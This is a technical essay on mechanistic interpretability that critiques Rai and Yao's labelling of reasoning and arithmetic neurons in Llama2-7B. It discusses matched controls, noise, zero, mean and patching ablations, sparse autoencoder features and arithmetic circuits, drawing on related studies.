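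A simpler explanation is that "1" is more like "6" than "Dawson" is. The input at these positions is a number in one case and a name in the other, so different neurons would probably be active even if the change had no effect on accuracy. Writing the correct answers as words would be a useful control. If "21 - 15 = six" kept accuracy high but had low overlap with the full prompt, the overlap would be measuring token similarity.

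### Four prompts without worked examples

Rai and Yao do report a positive correlation between a prompt's accuracy and the average activation of the labelled neurons, from a separate experiment without worked examples. They added one of four instructions to each problem and averaged the activations over the generated tokens. Accuracy was 11.06% with "Break this down", 7.05% with "Let's think step by step", 5.83% with a sentence recommending arithmetic and a logical approach, and 4.47% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step".

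Four points are too few to establish this, because a correlation between four pairs of numbers has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Even a real correlation would not show that activation causes success. If "Break this down" makes the model write more equations, the arithmetic neurons will be active more often whether or not they contribute to the answers.

To check whether wording alone could explain the result, they also counted the seed words and related tokens in the model's outputs, and found no positive correlation between this count and accuracy. This is the best evidence in the paper that the neurons carry information that the text does not. But the comparison is uneven, because the count grows with output length and an average activation does not. A fairer test would be to predict each neuron's activation from the current token and its position in the sentence, then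 check whether the unexplained part predicts correct answers.

Other work also gives little reason to think that more activation means better reasoning. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that prompts for written reasoning activated about 790,000 neurons on average, and standard prompts about 820,000. These figures include all feedforward neurons, so we can't infer from them how active the labelled ones were. The differences were largest in the last third of the layers.

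### What disappears with the text

Removing the text from the prompt reduces the connective neurons' activations from 226 to 85. Rai and Yao take this to show that textual explanations activate the neurons that determine the direction of the reasoning. But removing the text also removes every "First", "Then" and "So" that opened a step. There were 28 of these words, so the drop is about five activations per missing word. Several neurons can be active at one word, and each tends to stay active for a few tokens, so the missing words could account for the whole drop.

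The remaining 85 activations are harder to explain by the seed words, because neither the eight questions nor the bare equations contain any of them. Something else must also activate these neurons, perhaps the beginnings of sentences or words such as "after" and "now". Their average activation fell from 2.62 to 1.50, so they were presumably most active in the text that Rai and Yao removed.

The prompt with wrong answers keeps the connectives but makes the conclusions false, as in "So there must have been 21 - 15 = 1 trees." The connective neurons were active 221 times on this prompt, almost as often as with correct answers, so their activation evidently doesn't depend on whether an argument is valid. It could still depend on whether someone is drawing a conclusion, especially since the model processes "So" before it reaches the error.

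Rewriting the worked examples in two ways could separate the effect of the words from that of the inference. One version would keep the inferences but drop the connectives ("15 trees before, 21 after: 21 - 15 = 6 planted"). The other would use the connectives in a story without inferences ("First Ann fed the cat. Then she went out."). If the count falls in the first version and stays high in the second, the neurons respond to the words.

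Rai and Yao acknowledge part of the problem, writing that someone could easily "fake" these neurons' activation by prompting a model to produce a series of concept words without any reasoning.

### Features that respond to a few inserted words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on sparse autoencoder features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* These features are learned directions in the residual stream, not neurons, and the study's autoencoders have between 16,384 and 65,536 of them per layer.

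Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on text that contains reasoning than on other text. It must stay inactive on text without reasoning that contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider". It must also remain active when someone rewords the reasoning.

They selected candidates by the first condition. The reasoning texts came from two collections of written-out solutions, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, and the other texts came from a large web corpus. They cut every text to 64 tokens, took each feature's highest activation in it, and computed the standardised difference

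$$d = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning} - \text{mean on other text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}} .$$

The 100 features with the largest $d$ became candidates. Their average $d$ in the main experiments was between 0.68 and 1.04, which is a medium to large difference by the usual conventions. The two collections produced rather different candidates. In the Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 were the same, and one would expect more overlap from features for reasoning in general. Many studies would have called the candidates reasoning features without making this comparison.

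To test the second condition, they found the words that most strongly activated each feature and inserted a few of them into web text, typically three tokens in a text of 64. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting the words at the front or scattering them, and kept the one with the largest effect.

The experiment covered 22 configurations, which differed in the model, layer, text collection or ranking method. In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates became more active, counting effects as small as $d = 0.2$, and 23% to 66% showed large effects ($d$ of at least 0.8). Across all 22 configurations, the share that became more active ranged from 43% to 96%. Two older Gemma-2 models were much less sensitive, with large effects in at most 8% of candidates.

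The absolute change in activation can be large. Inserting a few words into ordinary web text raised the average activation of the candidates in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on reasoning text. Inserting random words in the same places would be a useful comparison, since out-of-place words may activate some features just by disrupting the text.

Candidate features that did not respond to inserted words went on to a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro examined what activated a feature, described the pattern and wrote two sets of texts. The first set contained the pattern but no reasoning, and a text counted as an example if it raised the feature above half of its highest activation on reasoning. The second set paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds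 and could stop after finding three examples of each kind.

None of the 248 features tested in the main experiments passed. One was strongly active on a passage in which a writer works out that a problem about Jane's 7 stickers requires subtraction. It was also strongly active on a text about stocking a break room "effectively" and "comprehensively", but inactive on a paraphrase in which the writer subtracts 4 stickers from 7 in plain sentences. Gemini described the feature as detecting first-person text with many adverbs like "effectively", together with "first" and "next".

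The result of zero out of 248 is less conclusive than it looks. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind, and three successes were enough to disqualify a feature, so even a fairly good one might fail. Running the same procedure on features with undisputed meanings, such as one for French text, would show how hard it is to pass. Some of the paraphrases also lose the reasoning. One passage calculated 63 × 400 by multiplying by 4 and then by 100. Its paraphrase says only that patterns such as powers of ten make large multiplications easier, so a reasoning feature should be less active on it.

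Ma and colleagues also explain why sparse autoencoders may favour wording. Suppose a passage of reasoning produces a vector with two parts: a fixed cue of size $a$ in one direction, from a word such as "wait", and variation of total size $b$ spread evenly over $n$ other directions, because people can phrase the same reasoning in many ways. A common way to train the autoencoder penalises the sum of its activations with a weight $\lambda$. In an idealised version, this reduces every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets the smaller ones to zero. The cue keeps the value $a - \lambda/2$, while the expected squared size of what survives of the variation is at most

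$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b} .$$

With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $n = 100$, the cue keeps 0.8 of its size, or 64% of its squared size. The variation has a typical size of 0.1 in each direction, below the cut-off of 0.2, and keeps at most 5.4% of its squared size.

This argument doesn't apply directly to Llama's neurons, because Llama's training included no such penalty on them. But Rai and Yao's search favours words more obviously, since it accepts only neurons with seed words among their top tokens. Ma and colleagues also stress that their results concern single features and that information about reasoning could be spread over many.

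### Testing a "therefore" neuron

The same conditions can be used to test a neuron such as L11N3000, which promotes "therefore" and "donc". The table compares a neuron that responds to the word, one that responds to the inference, and one that responds to the beginnings of sentences. A tick means the neuron should be active at or just after the words in italics.

| Control | Text | Word | Inference | Sentence beginning |
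|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | The number is even. *Therefore* its square is even. | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Word without inference | She misspelled the word *therefore* twice. | ✓ | | |
| Inference without the word | The number is even, *which makes* its square even. | | ✓ | |
| Paraphrase | Its square is even *because* the number is. | | ✓ | |
| Translation | Le nombre est pair, *donc* son carré est pair. | | ✓ | |
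| Neither | The number is even. *Yesterday* it rained. | | | ✓ |

The first row, which resembles nearly all of Rai and Yao's data, can't distinguish the three. The translation isn't decisive either, because a neuron could respond to "therefore" and "donc" as separate words without representing their shared meaning. The third row, which has no connective, is the most important for the inference label.

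A neuron that promotes "therefore" should also help the model choose the word just before it appears. Testing this requires nearly identical contexts that call for different connectives. *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (Pandia, Cong and Ettinger, 2021) adapts 30 such pairs from a psychology experiment. In one, Mr. Brown needs both glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. The missing connective is "therefore" or "so" if he then heads to the optician, and "however" or a similar word if he heads to the shoe store.

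The models Pandia and colleagues tested chose the original connective from 66 candidates in 42% to 66% of ordinary passages. On the controlled pairs, most models almost never got both halves right, and the best did so for 30% of pairs, compared with about 25% for guessing. These were small models from around 2019, so we can infer little about current ones from their scores. But the results do show that a model can predict connectives fairly well from surface cues, so success on ordinary text is weak evidence that a model represents inference.

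Their design needs a change for Llama, because the decisive word comes after the gap and Llama processes text only from left to right. One could leave out the connective and record the neuron's activation at "optician" and at "shoe store". An inference neuron should be more active at "optician", where the action follows from what came before. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tests what models infer about new entities from the connectives around them, so that models can't answer from world knowledge. Using invented nouns here would likewise rule out the familiar association between glasses and opticians as the cause of the activation.

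*Discursive Circuits* comes closer to such a test than any study of single neurons. In a version of GPT-2 medium trained for the task, about 200 connections between components were enough to recover around 90% of the model's preference for the right continuation. Random sets of that size recovered almost nothing. But a circuit for an unrelated task, predicting which name comes next in a sentence, recovered about 50%, so a large part of the effect isn't specific to discourse. The study also pairs each relation with one main connective, such as "so" for results. A circuit for results could therefore partly be a circuit for "so", and replacing "so" with "hence" would test this.

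Names for discourse neurons should also be checked against how often the neurons are active on ordinary text. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, examined all 3,072 neurons in the last feedforward layer of GPT-2 small on 512,000 tokens from Wikipedia. The labels include "discourse coherence" for a neuron active on 81.0% of tokens, "clausal continuation" for one active on 88.4% and "sequential structure" for one active on 91.4%. Each label is based on the words on which the neuron is active unusually often or unusually rarely. For example, the clausal neuron is active on "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause and inactive at clause boundaries.

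A neuron that is active on nine tokens out of ten is hardly selective for particular sequences. The threshold for counting a neuron as active was low, at an absolute activation of 0.1, and a higher one might reveal more selective behaviour. Balogh has better evidence for what seven such neurons indicate together. On average, the layer raised the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 when none of the seven was active and lowered it by 0.020 when all were. The model was also more confident before this layer when more of them were active. The neurons may track how predictable the text is, which would also change at sentence boundaries and connectives.

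### Comparing good and poor solutions

A different approach is to hold the type of text roughly constant and compare reasoning that succeeds with reasoning that fails. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Neuron Activation Differential Analysis*, had models write several solutions to each problem in the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They sorted the solutions by whether the answer was correct, and removed those that reached a correct answer through faulty steps. For each neuron they then computed

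$$r = \frac{\text{average activation strength in good solutions}}{\text{average activation strength in poor solutions}}$$

and kept neurons with a high ratio, using a cut-off of about 1.15. Both kinds of solution contain equations and connectives, so a neuron that only detects "therefore" has less of an advantage than in a comparison with web text.

Tang and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by 1.1 while the model solved new problems. In Llama 3.2 3B, this raised accuracy from 47.71% to 50.11%. Amplifying the most active neurons instead gave 47.34%, and amplifying random neurons gave 47.35%. In four other models, amplifying the selected neurons raised accuracy by between 1.9 and 2.5 percentage points. Setting the selected neurons to zero made the model fail most of the problems, while zeroing random neurons had little effect.

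Rai and Yao's method starts from the neurons with the largest activations. In the middle layers, the neurons that Tang and colleagues selected were often not among the most active, so a search that starts this way would miss many of them.

The gains are small, and the cut-off and the factor of 1.1 may have been tuned to the test problems, because the paper lists a single set for both development and testing. Wording could also still explain the gains. Correct solutions are probably more common for easy problems, and may be shorter and more conventional in style. The last layer contained more of the selected neurons than any other. Neurons there can only change the scores of the next token, so amplifying them directly changes which words the model produces. That could improve the answers without improving any earlier computation.

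*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) uses a similar contrast and finds a small set of neurons whose activations predict whether a solution will be correct. These predictions are useful for deciding when to intervene, but they don't show what the neurons represent. A neuron that is active when the model is uncertain could predict errors very well without encoding any mathematical idea.

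Tang and colleagues selected neurons before looking at their top tokens, the reverse of Rai and Yao's order. They repeated the selection for each branch of mathematics and kept the neurons selected for only one branch. Zeroing these neurons usually reduced accuracy most in the corresponding branch. One of the neurons for counting and probability, L19N4955 in Llama 3.2 3B, has "percentage", "percentages" and "percent" as its top tokens.

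This neuron is a better candidate for a percentage neuron than anything in Rai and Yao's results, because its activation differs between good and poor solutions and its top tokens share a clear theme. But Tang and colleagues chose it as one of three examples from the 1,071 neurons in that category, and they did not test it by itself. We also do not know whether it is active when a problem says "fifteen out of every hundred" without using the word "percent".

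## Disabling the neurons and measuring arithmetic accuracy

To test whether Llama2-7B needs the labelled neurons, Rai and Yao added Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the value vectors of all of them at once. The model's accuracy on GSM8K problems fell from 16.83% to 4.54%. When they added noise to an equal number of random neurons, accuracy fell to 11.37%.

These figures are from 2024, for a model that is now old and was never good at arithmetic. Of the 1,319 test problems, the model solved about 222 without noise, 60 with noise on the labelled neurons and 150 with noise on the random neurons. The difference of 90 problems between the two noise conditions is too large for the choice of test problems to explain.

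Rai and Yao concluded that the neurons are necessary for reasoning, but this is a little strong because the disturbed model still solves 60 problems. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of any single concept, because they added noise to all seven groups together, and more than half of the neurons were connective neurons.

### Why the random neurons are a weak control

With noise $\epsilon_j$ on each value vector, the layer's output becomes

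$$\sum_j m_j (v_j + \epsilon_j) = \sum_j m_j v_j + \sum_j m_j \epsilon_j .$$

The second sum is the disturbance. Each neuron multiplies its noise by its activation, so the noise it adds grows with the size of that activation, from zero when the neuron is inactive. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the 4,096 coordinates, the expected squared length of the disturbance in one layer is $4096\,\sigma^2 \sum_j m_j^2$, where the sum covers the disturbed neurons.

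Rai and Yao report an average activation of about 2.5 for the labelled neurons and 1.15 to 1.5 for random ones. If these averages are taken at face value, a labelled neuron adds a noise vector 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as a random one does, or 2.8 to 4.8 times as large in squared length.

However, the two averages may not be comparable. Weighting the seven concepts' averages by their activation counts gives the overall figure of 2.51, so this figure covers only the tokens at which a neuron was among the ten most active in its layer. Rai and Yao don't say which tokens the random average covers. If it covers all of them, the two figures measure different things. If it covers only top-ten tokens, it doesn't reflect how rarely a random neuron is among the ten most active.

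The second difference is probably the larger one. The full prompt has roughly 800 tokens, and an average neuron is in the top ten at 10 of every 11,008 tokens, so we would expect 113 random neurons to have about 80 top-ten activations in total. The labelled neurons had 1,119. They injected more noise because they were active more often, and punctuation neurons that were active equally often might have lowered accuracy just as much.

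A fair control would match each labelled neuron on three things:

- **Activation**, because it scales the noise. The match should hold at the same tokens, since noise at an equals sign may do more harm than noise at a comma.
- **Layer**, because a disturbance in layer 10 passes through many more later layers than one in layer 27.
- **Output size** (activation times value-vector length), because it is how much the model loses when someone switches the neuron off.

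Matched control neurons are easy to find among the candidates that Rai and Yao's search rejected because of their top tokens. Controls from this pool would differ from the labelled neurons mainly in the property used to label them. Drawing many control sets would also help, because one random set doesn't show how much the result varies between sets. If disabling the labelled neurons reduced accuracy more than disabling any of 99 matched sets, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1%.

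*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses this type of control for features that respond to a single token, comparing each with five random features of similar activation at the same positions. Disabling the single-token features did more damage, even among the quarter with the weakest activations, so activation size alone didn't explain the effect.

### The failure on Llama3-8B

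Rai and Yao could not repeat the experiment on Llama3-8B. Adding slight noise to just 10 to 20 random neurons reduced its accuracy from 45.23% to under 2%. They think the noise pushed the model's activations out of their normal range. Whatever the cause, the test can't show whether the labelled neurons matter more than random ones, because the random control already removes nearly all of the model's accuracy.

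Llama3-8B has about 459,000 feedforward neurons, so 20 of them are 0.004%. Switching neurons off is far less harmful than adding noise to them. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), the related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost all its accuracy on four benchmarks only when nearly 10% of its neurons, chosen at random, were switched off. Those neurons include units in the attention layers, but the share is still more than a thousand times larger than 0.004%. The noise is therefore a much more likely cause of the collapse than the loss of what those 20 neurons do.

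Rai and Yao don't report the size of their noise, and noise that looks small in each coordinate can be large relative to the whole vector. If a value vector has 4,096 coordinates and a length of 1, its coordinates have a typical size of 1/64, or about 0.016. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate has a length of about 6.4, more than six times the length of the vector. The same noise setting could also have a mild effect in one model and a severe effect in another with shorter value vectors.

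This casts doubt on the Llama2 result too. Adding noise to random neurons lowered that model's accuracy by 5.46 points, 44% of the drop from adding noise to the labelled neurons. If this was general damage, noise on the labelled neurons would have caused more of it, because they are more active.

### Noise, zero, mean and patched activations

Suppose a neuron with value vector $v$ has an activation of 3 on "14 + 23 =", −1 on "14 × 23 =", and 0.5 on average.

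| Intervention on "14 + 23 =" | What the neuron adds | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3v$ | |
| Noise on the value vector | $3v + 3\epsilon$ | $3\epsilon$ |
| Zero | 0 | $-3v$ |
| Mean | $0.5v$ | $-2.5v$ |
| Patched from "14 × 23 =" | $-v$ | $-4v$ |

The noise leaves the neuron's contribution in place and adds a disturbance that doesn't depend on the value vector $v$. A neuron with the same activations but a different value vector would cause the same disturbance. Rai and Yao's labels are based entirely on value vectors, so this experiment is a poor way to check them.

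Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways replacing an activation can hurt a model. Deletion removes information the model was using. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it in an abnormal state. Only the harm from deletion reflects how important the component was. They class added noise as a partial ablation, because the disturbed value still depends on the input.

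To reduce spoofing, they look for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathcal{L}\bigl(M_a(x), M(x)\bigr),$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_a(x)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. No constant carries any information about the input, so if another constant does more harm than $a^*$, the excess must be spoofing.

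In GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to supply the right name, replacing the median component's output with the best constant caused only 11.1% of the loss caused by zero and 33.0% of the loss caused by the mean. Most of the damage from zero ablation was therefore an artefact of using zero. These components were whole attention heads and feedforward layers, but zeroing a single neuron is milder because its activation is often already close to zero.

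*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that zero and mean ablation gave nearly the same pattern of accuracy drops in Llama models, with correlations of at least 0.988, because the average activations were almost zero. In GPT-2, where the averages were often not close to zero, the correlation was 0.541. The two methods could still give different results for a neuron that is strongly active throughout a maths problem, since its average activation would also be far from zero.

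The result of patching depends on how the two prompts differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, which finds components that distinguish the two people but misses any that only detect that both are political leaders. Similarly, patching from "50 + 12 =" into "14 + 23 =" would miss a neuron that detects addition, since both prompts are additions. Testing that neuron requires a second prompt with the same numbers and a different operation.

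Patching can also give a different result from zeroing. In the table, patching changes the neuron's contribution by $4v$ and zeroing changes it by $3v$. If the answer flips only when the change exceeds $3.5v$, the neuron looks necessary under patching but not under zeroing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that neither effect limits the size of the other. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that patching, like zeroing, often puts the model in an abnormal state, though this is sometimes harmless.

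For Llama's neurons, mean ablation seems a sensible default, with patching in activations from another operation as a second test. A result is more convincing if it holds under several methods. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used zero, mean and patched replacement in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. With all three methods, performance in a domain fell more when its own neurons were disabled than when another domain's were.

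### What accuracy on word problems leaves out

A drop in GSM8K accuracy would not show which ability the model had lost, even if the ablation and its control were perfect. To solve a GSM8K word problem, Llama2-7B has to understand the text, plan several steps, write them in English and do the arithmetic. Rai and Yao report only the share of correct final answers. They didn't test whether the model could still write fluently or do tasks without arithmetic, or whether disturbing the addition neurons harms addition more than division.

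In long solutions, a small loss of accuracy at each step also causes a larger loss in the final answer. Suppose every problem takes four steps and the model is equally likely to get each step right. An overall accuracy of 16.83% then corresponds to 64% accuracy per step, and an overall accuracy of 4.54% corresponds to 46%. A moderate loss of reliability in anything the model does at every step, including writing a grammatical sentence, would be enough to produce the reported drop.

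Fluency matters here because some of the labelled neurons promote common words. Noise on 65 neurons for words such as "then" and "so" could easily disrupt a solution in which almost every sentence starts with one of these words. Noise on L21N7027, the neuron for "+" and "and", could also affect ordinary sentences.

A model can also break down after a small intervention. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), switching off four specific neurons in small Llama 3.2 models increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to five or six orders of magnitude. Switching off only some of the four had little effect. Someone who tested such a model only on sums might wrongly conclude that these neurons were specific to arithmetic.

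### A test by operation

To test the labels for individual operations, one would disable each group of neurons separately and measure accuracy on every operation each time. The prompts should be single calculations such as "84 ÷ 6 =", so that writing skills hardly matter, and the intact model should answer all of them correctly. The answers should cover the same range for every operation. Having the model complete ordinary sentences as well would reveal general damage.

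The invented numbers below are drops in accuracy, in percentage points. Here the labels are right:

| Neurons disabled | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 45 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Subtraction | 7 | 40 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Multiplication | 3 | 4 | 50 | 9 | 2 |
| Division | 2 | 4 | 10 | 42 | 1 |
| Matched controls | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

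And here the damage is unspecific:

| Neurons disabled | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 30 | 34 | 41 | 46 | 25 |
| Subtraction | 28 | 33 | 40 | 47 | 24 |
| Multiplication | 31 | 35 | 42 | 45 | 26 |
| Division | 29 | 32 | 41 | 48 | 25 |
| Matched controls | 27 | 31 | 38 | 44 | 23 |

In the second table, disabling the addition neurons lowers addition accuracy by 30 points, but division accuracy falls the most in every row because division is the most fragile operation. Showing that the division neurons harm division more than addition when disabled is therefore not enough to establish that the neurons are specific to their operations. Disabling the addition neurons would also have to harm addition more than division.

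Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, express this as a specificity gap, which is the drop in accuracy on a task from disabling its own neurons minus the average drop from disabling the other tasks' neurons. For addition, the gap is 45 − (7 + 3 + 2)/3 = 41 points in the first table and 30 − (28 + 31 + 29)/3 ≈ 0.7 points in the second.

Disabling Rai and Yao's 18 addition neurons can reduce accuracy more than disabling their 2 subtraction neurons just because there are more of them. A researcher should adjust for this by giving each neuron group its own matched controls or by disabling the same number of neurons in each group.

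The real result might well fall between the two tables. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) ranked neurons in Llama 3 8B by how much they matter for each digit of the answer. In layer 17, addition and subtraction shared 36% of their top 50 neurons for the units digit but only 2% for the tens digit. If disabling the addition neurons also lowered accuracy on subtraction, but not on multiplication or division, "addition" would be too narrow a label for them.

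None of the recent studies of arithmetic neurons described here fills in the whole table, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) nearly fills one row. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues set 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B to zero, and accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. This effect is much larger than the one Rai and Yao found, even though it involved a quarter as many neurons and was achieved without adding noise. But the other tasks tested, such as finding the month six months after August, also rely on addition, so the result doesn't show whether the neurons are specific to addition.

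### Mathematics against other tasks

There is better evidence on whether a model has parts that matter for mathematics and not for other things. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, looked for single weights instead of whole neurons. They scored each weight as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2 ,$$

its absolute size times the overall size of the activations it multiplies. They took the weights with the highest scores on maths problems and removed those that also scored highly on a test of reading comprehension or general knowledge. Then they set the remaining weights to zero in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

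The models lost nearly all their ability to solve GSM8K problems, while their scores on the two other tests fell about as much as after zeroing random weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, this required zeroing less than 2% of the weights. When Christ and colleagues skipped the removal step, the models lost the other abilities as well. Many of the weights that matter most for maths evidently matter for other abilities too, and a search that uses only maths problems, like Rai and Yao's, will include them. An easy remedy would be to discard every candidate neuron that is also among the most active on ordinary text.

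GSM8K requires a long written answer, while the two comparison tests are multiple choice, so the models might have lost the ability to write out a solution rather than the ability to do mathematics. In the examples Christ and colleagues print, the solution to a maths problem does become incoherent. But the damage seems to be largely mathematical, because performance also collapsed on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, and mostly held up on WikiText, which tests the prediction of ordinary text. However, 2% of this model is over 20 million weights, spread fairly evenly over its layers, so the result does not isolate a handful of concept neurons.

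Li and Subramani studied neurons in five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each task, they used a fast approximation of patching to find the neurons with the most influence on the answer, set them to zero, and measured accuracy on all six tasks. The average specificity gap was 27 to 29 points, depending on how they selected the neurons, compared with only 1 to 5 points for whole attention heads and feedforward layers. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

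Small sets of neurons can be specific to a task, at least when researchers select them by their effects. But these sets describe individual sums poorly. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the important neurons in a typical example, so most of the neurons that matter for one example apparently don't matter for most of the others.

Li and Subramani also measure necessity relative to the control. They subtract the accuracy with the chosen neurons disabled from the accuracy with random ones disabled, and divide by the intact model's accuracy. For Rai and Yao's experiment, this gives (11.37 − 4.54) / 16.83, or about 0.41. Disturbing the labelled neurons thus reduced accuracy more than disturbing random ones did, by 41% of the model's original accuracy, and some of that difference is due to the extra noise.

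Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested sufficiency instead. They identified the most important 2.5% of connections between components for each of ten tasks, then kept only one task's connections intact while the model attempted another. Connections for arithmetic largely failed to support grammar tasks, and vice versa. The arithmetic prompts mixed addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the experiment doesn't separate the operations either.

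Their most useful control for a neuron like L21N7027 is a task with the same input but no calculation. The model is given "2 * 1 + 3" and has to spell it out as "two times one plus three". The connections for spelling out an expression differed considerably from those for calculating its value, although in Llama-3.1-8B the spelling connections could also support calculation reasonably well. If disabling L21N7027 harms spelling but not calculation, it is a neuron for the word "plus", regardless of how much it contributes to accuracy on word problems.

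## Searching for neurons by their effect on the answer

Rai and Yao began with seven concepts, looked for neurons whose top tokens matched them, and then tested whether the model depended on those neurons. Researchers can instead start from calculations the model gets right, find the neurons that affect the answer, and name them afterwards. This method can find neurons that don't promote any arithmetic word, and it provides some causal evidence for each one, though people still choose the names.

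### From layers to neurons

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) applied activation patching to questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" They patched the outputs of whole layers in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and three other models. In GPT-J, patching the feedforward layers around layer 20 at the last token had a large effect on the answer.

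Changing the operands usually changes the result too, so this experiment doesn't show whether those layers carry information about the result. The researchers repeated it with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. In the first experiment, the last-token outputs of the feedforward layers in the second half of GPT-J accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all feedforward layers at all positions (on a logarithmic scale). When the result was held fixed, their share was 4.4%. These layers therefore seem to carry information about the result, not just the operands.

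Stolfo and colleagues also separately patched the 4,096 coordinates of layer 19's output. They call these coordinates neurons, but they are not the layer's hidden units, each of which can contribute to every coordinate. Of the 400 most important coordinates for sums in digits, 50% were also among the top 400 for sums in words. The overlap was 22% to 23% with a task that only required finding a number in the prompt, and no higher than chance with factual questions.

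### The circuit for "226 − 68 ="

Nikankin and colleagues extended the method to hidden neurons. Each of their prompts has four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign. Llama3-8B, their main model, has a single token for each number up to 999, so it must produce the whole answer in one step. For each operation, they used 100 prompts to find the important components and another 100 to test them. The model answers all of these prompts correctly.

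They scored components by activation patching. Suppose that patching one component from "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =" lowers the probability of 158 from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003. The patching score averages the two relative changes:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{0.003 - 0.001}{0.001} + \frac{0.90 - 0.60}{0.60}\right] = 1.25 .$$

The first term contributes 80% of this score, although the probability of 38 barely changed in absolute terms. The ranking seems robust to this, because Nikankin and colleagues found the same most important components when they used logits instead of probabilities. A more serious limitation is that this patch changes the operands, the operator and the result together, so we can't tell from a high score which of them the component carries. The same-result control from Stolfo and colleagues would help distinguish them.

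The circuit they found works in three stages. The first feedforward layer adds information about each number at that number's own position. Attention heads then copy information to the equals sign from the first number (L16H21), the operator (L2H2) and the second number (L15H13). Finally, the feedforward layers from 16 onwards produce the answer. Other heads help with particular operations. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needs twenty.

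When the researchers kept only this circuit and set everything else to its average value, faithfulness averaged 0.96 and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90.

They then patched the neurons in the last 16 layers one at a time. The 200 neurons with the highest scores in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. That is 3,200 neurons per operation, nearly 30 times as many as Rai and Yao found for all seven of their concepts in Llama2-7B.

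Nikankin and colleagues write that roughly 45% of each operation's important neurons are unique to it, but their overlap figure suggests a smaller share. For each pair of operations, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either set, and the average was 54%. With 3,200 neurons per set, two operations would then share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each set, so at most about 30% could be unique to one operation.

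### How a neuron gets its label

Nikankin and colleagues describe each important neuron by a rule about numbers, which they call a heuristic. They looked at many activation patterns and defined five types of rule:

- A number lies in a certain range.
- A number leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- A number has certain digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
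- The two operands are equal.
- The result is one of two to four unrelated values (for division only).

The first three types can apply to either operand or to the result. An algorithm then compares every important neuron with every rule, separately for each operation:

1. Record the neuron's activation at the equals sign for all pairs of operands from 0 to 300.
2. If the rule concerns the result, multiply each activation by the score of the right answer in the neuron's vocabulary projection. This gives the neuron's direct contribution to that answer.
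3. List the prompts that fit the rule, and call their number $k$.
4. List the $k$ prompts for which the neuron has the highest values.
5. Assign the rule to the neuron if at least 60% of the prompts are on both lists.

Step 2 combines what a neuron responds to with what it promotes, whereas Rai and Yao's labels depend only on what it promotes. The algorithm found at least one rule for 91% of the important neurons.

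This percentage is hard to judge without knowing how often the algorithm would label an unimportant neuron. The list of rules is long, with 249 remainder rules alone (83 each for the first operand, the second operand and the result). Broad rules are also easier to match than narrow ones. Of the 45,451 subtractions in this range with a result of at least zero, about half have an even first number, while about 9% have a result from 150 to 180.

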